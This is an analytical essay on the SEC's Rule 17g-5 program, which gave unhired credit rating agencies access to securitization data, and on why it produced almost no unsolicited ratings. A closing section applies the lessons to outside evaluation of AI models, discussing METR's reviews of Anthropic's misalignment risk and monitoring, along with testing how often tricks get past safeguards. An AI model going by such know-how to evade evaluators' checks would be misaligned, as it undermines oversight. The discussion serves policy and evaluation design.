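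Dogwood's rating is worth having under the first theory because it adds an opinion, but a third opinion is nearly worthless under the second because Alder's security already has its license. The petition favors the second theory and argues that ratings have "little informational value." Evidence from before the crisis doesn't fully support that claim, since even badly inflated mortgage ratings helped separate safer deals from riskier ones. Each theory probably holds for some buyers, and sometimes both hold for the same buyer at different times.

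A manager may even prefer the disputed security. Suppose two securities have AAA ratings from Birch and Cedar, but Alder's also has an A from Dogwood and pays 0.2 percentage points more in interest. A fund that puts $50 million into Alder's security earns an extra $100,000 a year without breaking its guidelines. The manager looks better than competitors if the loans perform well, and can point to the two AAA ratings if they fail.

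Other investors would be more careful, and the price can change even if some investors ignore Dogwood's rating. Suppose Alder wants to sell a senior layer of $480 million and investors are ready to buy $900 million. If Dogwood's rating halves that demand to $450 million, Alder cannot sell the whole layer on the original terms. Raising the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points would cost Alder $480,000 a year, enough to make a lenient rating less attractive.

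If investors are ready to buy $1.5 billion, however, Alder can lose half of them and still sell everything without changing the terms. An outside warning therefore has the least effect when investors are competing for securities, which is also when weak ratings are easiest to sell. The mortgage market was like this in 2005 and 2006.

Agencies have published too few unsolicited ratings to show how investors would usually respond. Investors, issuers and agencies largely praised the program, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics*. But investors could praise a free rating without valuing it much, and Morningstar had found none willing to pay for one. A typical unsolicited rating would most likely change prices modestly on some deals and have little effect on buyers who follow an index or only need to satisfy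 their guidelines.

### The threat of exposure

The program could still have worked if hired agencies feared unsolicited ratings. The SEC argued in 2009 that opening the data would make it easier for a hired agency to resist pressure from an arranger, because any favoritism "could be exposed to the market" through other agencies' ratings. Tax authorities similarly audit a small share of returns to keep other taxpayers honest.

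An agency that cares only about profit will not inflate a rating if:

*probability of an outside rating × damage from exposure > gain from inflating*

Suppose Birch would gain $0.5 million by inflating its rating of Alder's deal, counting the fee and the business that a satisfied arranger might bring. If exposure would cost Birch $5 million, the probability of an outside rating must exceed 10 percent to deter it. A smaller loss would require a higher probability.

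| Damage from exposure | Probability needed to deter a gain of $0.5 million |
|---|---|
| $10 million | More than 5% |
| $5 million | More than 10% |
| $1 million | More than 50% |
| $0.5 million or less | No probability is high enough |

The table assumes that any outside rating is lower than Birch's and that investors take it seriously. If they ignore half of such ratings, Dogwood has to publish twice as often to pose the same threat, and 10 percent becomes 20 percent. The threat therefore depends on investor demand, because Birch has no reason to fear a rating that investors will ignore.

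#### How likely an outside rating was

Agencies rated 588 new US deals in 2016 across the asset-backed, commercial mortgage and residential mortgage categories that the SEC staff tracked. Outsiders choosing deals at random would have needed about 59 unsolicited ratings to cover 10 percent of them. But outsiders would not choose at random, and if 30 of the deals had inflated ratings that they could recognize, four low ratings a year would have been enough to cover 10 percent of those.

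One mid-sized agency could have produced four ratings, which makes the SEC's idea more reasonable than it may look in hindsight. Yet the searches and inquiries that covered the program's first nine years found none.

Birch acts on its estimate of how likely an outside rating is, and in June 2010 nobody knew how likely one would be. Suppose Birch expected outside ratings on two of every ten deals, and gave that guess as much weight as ten deals of actual experience. After ten deals without an outside rating, its estimate would fall to two in 20, or 10 percent, and after one more the threat would no longer deter it. S&P rated 201 asset-backed deals in 2016, so an agency that busy would reach this point in a few weeks. A more cautious agency would take longer, but every year without an outside rating would lower its estimate.

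Birch can also work out that Dogwood has little reason to publish an unsolicited rating. The comparison with tax audits fails here because a tax authority pays its auditors to look for problems, and they lose nothing by finding one. The SEC gave outsiders access to the files but didn't assign anyone to review them.

#### How much damage exposure would do

A single dissenting rating proves little, because Birch can answer that Dogwood used a harsher model, lacked information or wanted attention, and it may be several years before anyone can tell from the loans' performance who was right. If Dogwood's rating is only one grade lower, investors may see an ordinary disagreement. The damage to Birch is greater if several outsiders agree with Dogwood, or if one finds a plain error in Birch's work.

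The damage from exposure may also grow more slowly than the gains from inflating ratings. Suppose each deal has a 12 percent chance of getting an outside rating, and exposure costs Birch $5 million. Inflating one rating then has an expected cost of $0.6 million and gains Birch $0.5 million, so it stays honest. Inflating 20 ratings gains it $10 million. If every exposure costs another $5 million, the expected cost is $12 million and Birch still stays honest. But if the first exposure does all the harm, Birch can lose at most $5 million, so inflating all 20 ratings is profitable even though exposure is almost certain.

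The companion rule on rating histories could also expose an agency's mistakes, more slowly but without unsolicited ratings. It required agencies to publish their rating actions on securities first rated since June 26, 2007, with a delay of up to 12 months for ratings that issuers had paid for and 24 months for others. The rule may have restrained some agencies, but the published histories don't include the analysis behind a rating, and a mistake usually becomes visible only after a downgrade.

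#### A benefit that needed no outside ratings

Before the program, Alder could have told Birch about storm damage to some of the houses and left it out of Cedar's file. Cedar might then have given a higher rating in good faith. The program makes this harder because Alder has to post whatever it gives either agency. "Rating agency information arbitrage has been eliminated," Kevin Duignan, Fitch's global head of structured finance, told Inside Mortgage Finance. He said the agencies were all getting the same information and knew it.

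If Duignan was right, the program prevented one kind of rating shopping without a single unsolicited rating. But this is one executive's view, and "eliminated" is a strong word, because the rule leaves arrangers to judge which parts of a phone call they must write down. Arrangers can also still choose the agency with the most generous model, even when every agency has the same information.

### Whether silence could mean success

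The lack of low unsolicited ratings might mean that the threat of them kept the hired agencies honest, leaving outsiders no inflated ratings to contradict. A program that deterred all inflated ratings and one that nobody used would both produce no low unsolicited ratings, so their absence alone doesn't show whether the threat worked.

Some evidence supports it. Morningstar said that rating shopping was "alive and well" but that agencies had not so far lowered their standards, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Rule Ineffective Against Rating Shopping, CRAs Standing Firm on Rating Methodologies*. Morningstar was complaining about arrangers' tight control over the choice of agencies, so it had little reason to flatter the agencies that got the work. Investors who had just lost money on AAA securities were also likely to be suspicious, which would make it harder for agencies to get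 away with inflated ratings.

But Morningstar's remark also shows why the reply fails for rating shopping. Even if every agency is honest, the ones an arranger passes over already hold the lower opinions that the SEC wanted published. Moody's and Fitch had such opinions of Exeter's bonds but did not publish them as ratings.

Successful checking should also have produced unsolicited ratings that confirmed the hired agencies' work, because the 10 percent condition required an agency that opened many files to issue some ratings of its own, even if it agreed with every rating it checked. No one has reported any such confirming ratings.

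Deterrence is also unlikely to last if nobody checks the ratings. If outsiders trust the hired agencies and stop looking, the agencies will eventually notice and can inflate ratings again at little risk. Ratings might stay honest for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or of SEC examiners, but then the program would not be the cause.

### Rating quality and shopping after 2010

Studies of ratings issued after the crisis give reasons to doubt that competition made agencies stricter. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) examined what happened when new agencies began rating structured products at a time when the established agencies had very poor reputations and could earn relatively little from inflating ratings.

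The new agencies issued higher ratings than the established ones. The gap was largest for interest-only securities, which pay investors a share of the borrowers' interest but none of the principal. Flynn and Ghent also found suggestive evidence that the established agencies became more generous as the new agencies gained market share in a product. To avoid mistaking cause for effect, they measured that market share in ways that the established agencies' ratings could not have influenced. The established agencies' ratings also rose with rating shopping.

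The SEC had hoped that more agencies would mean more criticism, but in this study the newcomers, which had the most to gain from a reputation for independence, gave higher ratings. Those ratings were not necessarily inflated, since the newcomers' models could have been better. Arrangers also tend to hire a newcomer for the deals it rates most favorably, which would raise its average rating even if it never inflated one. But that selection is a form of rating shopping, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the program was keeping shopping in check.

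Baghai and Becker (2020) studied how S&P recovered after damaging its reputation. S&P lost access to much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities after a procedural mistake in 2011. Several agencies usually rate each security, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same security. This controls for most differences in the quality of the underlying loans.

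S&P eased its standards relative to the other agencies, and arrangers began to hire it for more deals at the same time, although it did not recover all the business it had lost. Baghai and Becker concluded that an agency whose reputation has been harmed can regain market share by issuing optimistic ratings. They measured relative generosity, so their result does not establish that S&P's new ratings were too high, since S&P might have been too strict before.

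The study only partly supports the deterrence model. S&P's loss of business shows that a public mistake can be very expensive, perhaps far more so than the $5 million in the example. But if the agency can earn part of that back by becoming more lenient, the lasting damage is smaller than the initial loss suggests. Arrangers choose who rates the next deal, and some may prefer an agency known for generous ratings. S&P's mistake also came to light without an unsolicited rating from a competitor.

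The SEC later banned S&P for a year from rating commercial mortgage deals that pool many borrowers' loans. S&P rated none of the 60 such deals in 2015 and five of 57 in 2016, after the ban ended. In 2023 it rated 13 of 26, according to the SEC staff's 2024 report. An agency can therefore return from a complete absence, but these counts don't show how S&P won the work.

After S&P's return, investors worried about an "arms race" among agencies that would let issuers take more risk, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS*. Moody's was arguing that loans to single borrowers had defaulted rarely enough to justify higher loan-to-value limits at each rating. If the AAA limit on a $100 million building rose from $40 million to $45 million, the issuer could sell another $5 million of AAA securities. Moody's may have been right about the default record, but the program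 had been in force for more than five years and did not seem to reassure investors.

### Why these studies do not test the program

Flynn and Ghent compared new agencies with established ones, and Baghai and Becker compared S&P with its competitors. The program applied to all of these agencies. If it had made every agency somewhat stricter, the differences between them could have stayed the same. The studies show that leniency and shopping continued under the program, but not whether they would have been worse without it.

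Simply comparing ratings before and after June 2010 would not answer that either, because other events could have changed ratings. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act the following month, agencies had begun publishing their rating histories, and lenders and investors were still reacting to the crisis. The deals changed too, so a researcher would have to adjust for the risk of the loans and then wait years to compare the ratings with actual losses.

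A better test would compare deals covered by the program with similar deals outside it. The wholly foreign deals that the SEC exempted are a closer match than company bonds, which are also outside the program but differ too much from structured products for a fair comparison. For example, if agencies raised the loss protection required for AAA after June 2010 from 20 to 24 percent on American deals and from 18 to 21 percent on exempt foreign deals, the increases would be four and three percentage points. The program's estimated effect would be the difference, one percentage point.

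That estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Europe soon had a government debt crisis and new rating regulations, either of which could explain the one-point difference. Arrangers could also choose whether to market a deal to American investors, so those with the most to hide might have sold their securities abroad to stay exempt. Researchers would need to show that the two groups had followed similar trends before 2010 and that arrangers had not sold abroad to avoid the rule.

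## Proposals to repair or replace the program

In July 2010, only seven weeks after the program began, Congress ordered the SEC to study a replacement that would stop arrangers from choosing their raters. Later proposals were mostly narrower. They would give outsiders better data, pay them for second opinions, or make investors take more notice of accurate agencies. The most recent, from 2025, would end the posting of data.

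### The Franken amendment

The program depended on agencies rating deals without being paid by arrangers. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken of Minnesota, which the Senate passed by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010, arrangers would still have paid for ratings, but a board would have chosen the agency for the initial rating. Most of the board's members would have represented investors. It would have decided which agencies were qualified to rate structured products and assigned one to each arranger that applied, perhaps by lottery or rotation.

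Three honest agencies would require 8, 10 and 12 percent loss protection for the $500 million pool. An arranger that can choose always hires the one requiring 8 percent. A lottery would send each agency a third of such deals, raising the average requirement to 10 percent and shrinking the average AAA layer from $460 million to $450 million. Some deals would still go to the most lenient agency, but the bias from shopping would disappear. Agencies would also have less reason to inflate ratings, since pleasing an arranger would no longer win an agency that arranger's next deal.

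The arranger would have to accept the agency drawn. If it could withdraw the deal, swap a few loans and apply again, its chance of getting the most lenient agency would rise from 33 percent with one draw to 56 percent with two. As Parsont describes the plan, the board would allocate only the initial rating, so the arranger could pay for more. Alder could then add a flattering second rating, but investors would still see the assigned agency's opinion.

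An agency that is guaranteed work has less incentive to do it well. Suppose six agencies share 1,480 deals a year equally, or about 247 each. An agency that cuts $20,000 of analysis from every deal saves $4.9 million a year and still gets its 247 deals. The board could send more work to agencies with better records, but it would first have to define a good record.

### The study that ended in a roundtable

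House and Senate negotiators replaced the Franken amendment with section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the SEC to study the idea first. According to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the study had to cover conflicts of interest in both the issuer-pay and subscriber-pay models. It also had to consider whether a utility or a self-regulatory organization, an industry body with legal powers over its members, could assign raters.

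If the SEC later wrote a rule, the Act required it to adopt the Franken system unless it determined that an alternative would better serve the public interest and protect investors. But the Act required a rule only if the SEC found one "necessary or appropriate," and it set no deadline.

The SEC staff reviewed 32 comment letters, six of them from NRSROs, according to a notice on JD Supra. The staff's report was due in July 2012. The SEC's *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study* lists two meetings between Franken and SEC officials that month, the second with Senator Charles Schumer also present. The report reached Congress on December 18, five months late.

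According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the staff examined three options: creating an assignment system, modifying the Rule 17g-5 program, or paying agencies in some other way that rewarded accuracy. They described the costs and benefits of each but recommended only that the SEC hold a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the options. This postponed the decision Congress had asked for. The program was then two and a half years old, and it may have seemed too early to abandon it.

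At the roundtable on May 14, 2013, one panel discussed the program and another discussed assignment. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* asked the assignment panel how a board could measure an agency's past performance, whether doing so would interfere with the substance of ratings, what conflicts of interest the board would have, and whether agencies should be free to stay out.

#### Measuring performance

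Suppose Birch's AAA securities each have a 0.5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and Cedar's each have a 1 percent chance. If each agency has rated 50 such securities and defaults are independent, Birch has a 78 percent chance of seeing no defaults and Cedar has a 61 percent chance. The board would often have to compare two agencies with no defaults, even though Cedar's securities are twice as risky. In practice, the comparison would be even harder because structured securities tend to default together in a recession and hardly at all in good years.

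Agencies also dispute what a rating means. Moody's says that its ratings do not predict which bonds in a category will default, only that higher categories should have fewer defaults. On that view, one AAA default does not prove that the rating was wrong. The board could use a faster measure, such as how often an agency downgrades a security within a year of rating it, but an agency could improve that score by delaying downgrades.

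Any measure of accuracy the board chose would also influence how agencies rate. Congress has forbidden the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings, and a board that rewarded one definition of accuracy would push agencies to build their models around it. If they all did, investors would lose the variety of opinion the SEC had wanted.

#### The board's own interests and the agencies' way out

Investors do not always want strict ratings. An insurer that already owns a security benefits from a high rating if its regulator lets it hold less capital against that security, while a fund considering buying it would rather know the full risk. Both interests would influence the decisions of a board with an investor majority.

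Agencies might also decline to participate. Those that already win plenty of work from arrangers have little reason to join a voluntary system. If the system is compulsory, they can give up their registration, because no agency has to be an NRSRO. Parsont called this "NRSRO Nullification." He thought the seven smallest agencies were more likely to leave than Moody's, S&P and Fitch. That would return the regulated market to the three firms whose dominance Congress wanted to reduce.

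Agencies had recently escaped another reform in a similar way. The Dodd-Frank Act was meant to expose them to negligence claims over misleading ratings in the documents that companies file to sell securities. But an agency was liable only if it consented to the use of its rating in these documents, and soon after the Act passed, the agencies collectively refused.

The SEC has not adopted an assignment system, but the objections do not show that one would be worse than issuer-pay. A plain lottery would end the shopping for initial ratings without a measure of accuracy. But it would need another way to keep agencies from doing careless work, such as SEC examinations or the threat of removal from the board's list.

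### Whether equal access could suffice

Parsont's 2012 article considered whether the SEC could rely solely on the program, which he called the Equal Access Rule. He expected agencies to keep pleasing issuers even in unsolicited work, so he wanted the SEC to add half of the Franken plan. The plan's board would assess each agency's performance and publish the results, but would not assign rating work. He thought it was premature to assign deals by performance while the market had no accepted definition of accuracy.

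Parsont aimed his proposal at investor demand. The Dodd-Frank Act had told regulators to remove ratings from their rules and find other standards of creditworthiness. Parsont suggested letting fund managers and other fiduciaries keep relying on ratings under these standards. To do so, a manager who used an agency that the board considered a good performer would have to certify that she agreed with the board's definition of accuracy, while one who used a poor performer would have to explain publicly why she disagreed with the board's method.

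Suppose the board ranks Dogwood well and Birch badly. A pension fund can still buy a security that only Birch has rated, but its manager has to defend the choice in public. Some managers would avoid such securities, which would give Alder a reason to hire Dogwood. If the board also scored unsolicited ratings, Dogwood could earn its ranking before any arranger had hired it, and so would have a reason to use the program's data.

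A poor definition of accuracy would do less damage than in an assignment system, because managers could reject the board's definition. But this helps only if managers do reject poor definitions. Signing a certificate is much easier than publishing an argument, so many would probably sign whatever the board had decided, and would then be relying on a ranking of the agencies instead of on the agencies themselves. The ranking would also be based on too few defaults, as an assignment formula would be, and a new agency would have no record to rank.

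### Better data and more freedom to use it

Some changes would keep the program and improve the terms for non-hired agencies. The SEC could set a minimum period between posting the final data and selling the securities, give these agencies a right to question arrangers, or replace the 10 percent condition with the record-keeping that DBRS had suggested. These changes would reduce the cost of producing a rating and might improve its quality, but they would not provide the money to produce it. The experience with public auto loan files suggests that easier access alone would not have been enough to bring about unsolicited ratings.

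In 2008 the SEC proposed opening the files to investors and academics, who would not have to worry about offending an arranger. An economist's paper might appear three years after the sale, too late to warn the first buyers, but Birch would know that such papers were coming. An investment fund could move faster, but it would have a strong reason to keep a valuable discovery secret until it had traded on it.

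Borrowers' privacy is a serious obstacle to publishing loan tapes. A tape omits names, but someone who knows a loan's size, its date and the house's area may be able to find the borrower in public property records. Removing those details protects borrowers but makes the tape less useful. Arrangers could also avoid public disclosure by selling privately, unless the SEC extended the requirement to private sales. A narrower rule could give access to researchers who promised confidentiality and published only results for whole pools, since most tests of a rating do not require publishing details of individual loans.

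The SEC could also let agencies use the files for commentary, a possibility Kane raised in 2020. Of the changes to the program itself, this is the most likely to produce something, because agencies already write commentary using other sources.

Even if the SEC settled arrangers' concerns about confidentiality, a rating agency could still lose money by publishing a short comment on a deal. Suppose Dogwood would spend $15,000 researching and checking a two-page note on Alder's deal and gain publicity worth $20,000, for a net gain of $5,000. Dogwood also expects to earn $225,000 in profit from Alder over the next three years. If the note carries even a 3 percent chance of losing that business, the expected loss is $6,750, so publishing is not worthwhile. Dogwood could write about weak appraisals across the whole market without offending any one arranger. That would give investors some information,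 but they still would not know which AAA rating to doubt.

### Paying for a second opinion

A more direct remedy for the missing income is to pay outsiders. The SEC could collect a fee on every new deal and use the money to have a second agency, chosen at random, rate a sample of them. In the deterrence example, where inflating a rating gains Birch $0.5 million and exposure costs it $5 million, checking 12 percent of deals would be enough to deter Birch from inflating ratings. With 1,480 new deals a year, the SEC would need about 178 ratings. At the illustrative cost of $135,000 each, they would cost $24 million a year, nearly twice the estimated cost of the existing program. The fee would be about $16,200 for each new deal.

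The fee would let Dogwood afford the work but would not give it a reason to be frank. Starting from scratch, Dogwood lost $155,000 by publishing a low rating of Alder's deal. A payment of $135,000 reduces the loss to $20,000. If Dogwood instead agrees with Birch that the senior layer deserves AAA, it risks none of Alder's business and at worst breaks even. Raising the fee doesn't change the comparison, because Dogwood receives it whichever rating it gives. Without further protection, paid outsiders might confirm the ratings they were supposed to check.

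The paying body could hire only firms that do no business with arrangers, but few such firms have the skill to rate these deals, and those that do might hope arrangers will hire them later. It could instead pay a bonus when a dissenting rating proved right, but this would again require a measure of accuracy and years of waiting.

Requiring two paid ratings is simpler, and the European Union has required them for structured products since 2013. But the arranger chooses both agencies, so the agency that wanted 12 percent would still earn no fee and have no reason to publish its opinion.

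### The case for repeal

CREFC, MBA and SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025) asked the SEC to stop requiring arrangers to post data. The three groups represent commercial property lenders and investors, mortgage bankers, and securities firms. They wrote that they knew of no unsolicited rating since 2010 and of no investor who had asked an outside agency for one. They said the posted files "remain unused by non-engaged NRSROs," but gave no figures on website visits.

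The groups' best argument concerns phone calls. The rule requires an arranger to post information at the same time the hired agency receives it. Compliance rules often prevent market participants from recording calls, so someone has to write a summary, which can't be posted until after the call. An arranger that talks to an analyst may therefore be breaking its promise even if it posts a full note that afternoon. The groups said that many arrangers use slow written exchanges instead, which delay information for the hired agency as well. Someone would still have to write the summary, but the SEC could remove the legal doubt without repealing the rule by allowing a day or two to post it.

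The groups also objected to posting communications about every loan for the life of a deal. This work takes up most of the program's estimated hours, but it also supplies the payment records that outsiders could use most easily. Where vendors already sell those records, little would be lost by ending the duplication.

The petition argued that other rules, including SEC registration, the separation of analysts from sales staff and the publication of rating histories, would still restrain conflicts of interest. These rules are useful, but investors cannot learn from them which agencies an arranger passed over. Rating shopping continued while all these rules were in force.

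Repeal could also remove a benefit that exists even if no outside agency uses the websites. CREFC (2025), in a note on a September 2025 meeting with the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, described the website as making anything given to one hired agency available to the others. Without the posting requirement, an arranger could again tell one hired agency about storm damage and not tell another. The SEC could prevent this by requiring arrangers to give all their hired agencies the same information, and close the sites to everyone else. Arrangers would still have to keep track of their calls, so they would save less than under full repeal.

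The petition calls for deleting the two paragraphs on posting data for initial ratings and for surveillance. If the SEC did only that, hired agencies would still have to list deals, and arrangers would still have to promise a website, which would hold little except due diligence forms. The SEC would presumably have to remove or rewrite those requirements as well.

### The SEC's reconsideration since 2019

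The SEC reopened the question when it ordered the staff evaluation in August 2019. Six months later, Kane asked for views on possible repairs and on whether there were other ways to address the issuer-pay conflict.

She also pointed to the Fixed Income Market Structure Advisory Committee, a panel of market participants and outside experts that the SEC had formed in 2017. The committee was considering whether different payment models could bring rating agencies' interests closer to investors'. Kane warned that "one size may not fit all," since corporate bonds and the many kinds of asset-backed securities have different buyers and risks.

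In June 2020 the committee recommended more disclosure by agencies and issuers, and asked the SEC to explore letting bondholders vote on the agencies that issuers choose. A vote suits a company that sells bonds regularly, but a new securitization trust has no bondholders until after the agencies have rated it. Its bondholders could at most confirm or replace the agency that monitors the deal. The owners of different layers might also disagree, because those at the bottom may want a lenient agency that keeps the price of their securities up, while those at the top would gain from an early warning. Even so, the risk of losing monitoring fees in a vote would give an agency some reason to care what investors thought of it.

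The SEC does not appear to have published the staff evaluation or acted on the committee's proposal for a vote. The next effort came from an industry group, CREFC, which filed the petition on November 12, 2025. CREFC then repeated its request in a response to an SEC concept release (an early call for comments) on the registration and disclosure rules for asset-backed securities. It met with staff of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance about that release on March 5, 2026, according to the SEC's comment file.

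The SEC could use that project to change the program. CREFC's *Administration Posts Updated Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the SEC was aiming to propose new registration and disclosure rules in October. The notice did not mention Rule 17g-5, and the SEC could publish the new rules without changing that rule.

As of mid-November 2026, the SEC's public rulemaking index listed neither that proposal nor any proposed or final change to Rule 17g-5 since the November 2025 petition. The petition treated the posting requirements as current law and is the latest document to confirm them directly. There has been no sign of a repeal since, so the program appears to remain in force as of December 2026.

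## What the program implies for mandated access by AI evaluators

Like arrangers, AI developers hold most of the information an outsider would need to judge their products. Congress is considering bills that would require developers to grant forms of evaluator access to their most capable systems, meaning the right of an outside party to test a system or see its developer's internal information. The Rule 17g-5 program gave outsiders a similar right, but they hardly used it.

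Writers on AI governance have drawn lessons from rating agencies. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) called the agencies' failure in the mortgage crisis "a cautionary tale" for plans to have approved private firms regulate AI. It stressed that the agencies faced little competition and had escaped liability by presenting their ratings as opinions. Two papers on who should check AI systems, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) and *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), cite research on credit ratings, and the 2024 paper also cites Kane's speech about the SEC's oversight of the agencies. But no published work on AI governance appears to discuss the data access program itself, so any lesson from it is an inference from one industry to another.

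### Kinds of evaluator access

Any customer can use a model's public interface. An evaluator with only this access sends the model questions and studies the answers. Researchers call this black-box testing because the evaluator can't see how the model works. Deeper technical access lets the evaluator examine the model itself, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes before answering or by testing a version without the usual safeguards. Access to internal documents covers what the developer knows, including its test results, incident records and risk reports, and can extend to interviews with staff.

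Suppose a developer, Elm, sells a model that refuses to help with computer break-ins. An evaluator, Fern, can learn from the public interface how often the model refuses. Fern needs a version without safeguards to find out whether the model could carry out a break-in if someone got past them, and needs Elm's logs to find out whether the model has already attempted one inside Elm.

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), earlier research found black-box access insufficient for many rigorous audits. Developers decide who gets more.

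### What current laws and bills require

The most detailed terms are in the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They can skip this for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if they searched early and still found no qualified evaluator.

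After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data, the developer must not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

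California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose the extent of their involvement when it releases a new model. It doesn't have to give those third parties any particular access. According to *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, New York's RAISE Act also requires only a description, and it neither specifies who is qualified to assess a model nor requires developers to share the results with regulators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed to gain traction, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

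Three federal bills would go further, though none had passed by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. However, the version she and other members introduced in July included independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

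The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors also want civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor that Elm hires would be in Birch's position, not Dogwood's, because Elm would choose it and could replace it.

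### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates advanced AI models. In October and November 2026 it published reviews of Anthropic, a leading developer. No law required Anthropic to cooperate, and the two organizations agreed on the terms themselves.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), tested Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm was unlikely to come from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

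According to a Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the methods in Anthropic's report would reliably have detected a higher risk. The article adds that examples in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that they recommended publishing four of the items Anthropic had withheld.

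In the November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

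METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version called a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

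Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader access for a METR team on October 15, five days before the first of these reviews came out. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms of the three arrangements differ.

| | October review | November assessment | Team announced October 15 |
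|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | The internal risk report | The private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees |
| Limits on access | Nothing beyond the report | Anthropic could decline requests | No customer data or legally privileged material, and normally nothing on model architecture |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any nonpublic information | No veto, but can redact information in preset categories |

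### Usable access

Non-hired rating agencies got the arranger's files but had no right to ask for explanations of them. METR got explanations through interviews, and SecureBio, a research organization that studies biological threats, got them by putting questions to Anthropic. SecureBio received an unredacted risk report, 110 pages of additional material and answers to more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to 春夏冬.

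But Anthropic could set limits as the work went on. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. A statute that requires only "appropriate access" would let a developer do the same. To prevent that, the statute would have to name the kinds of access it grants, set deadlines for answering questions, and have a regulator rule on refusals.

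The amount of testing matters too. Suppose a trick gets past Elm's safeguards once in a hundred tries. With 50 tries, Fern has about a 39 percent chance of seeing the trick work at least once. With 500 tries, the chance is over 99 percent. If Elm charges Fern its normal prices or limits how many questions it can send, Fern might report that the safeguards held when it had only run out of tries.

The SEC wanted outside ratings before investors bought the securities, but it set no minimum time for the work. AI bills face a similar timing problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework under which a government evaluator would test each model before release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would depend on the evaluator having enough staff to finish on time. A rule that applied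 only at release could also come too late, because developers use models internally first. METR's November assessment covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try them itself.

Developers have good reason to want confidentiality. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May others probed its systems. METR believes neither group reached sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

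The SEC dealt with confidentiality by admitting only registered rating agencies, which excluded academics and everyone else. An AI statute could set stricter security requirements for more sensitive access. Only small, vetted teams would see internal documents, a larger group of researchers could use deeper technical access under supervision, and anyone could test the public interface.

### Freedom to publish

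An agency that used the SEC's program could publish a rating but not the loan records behind it. Readers of METR's November assessment were in much the same position. They saw METR's estimate, but Anthropic had redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Most readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, as investors had to trust Birch's.

Anthropic said that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason also serves its commercial interests, but it shouldn't be dismissed for that. If faster AI progress is itself dangerous, publishing information that speeds it up could do harm, while publishing a loan tape mainly threatens an arranger's business and borrowers' privacy.

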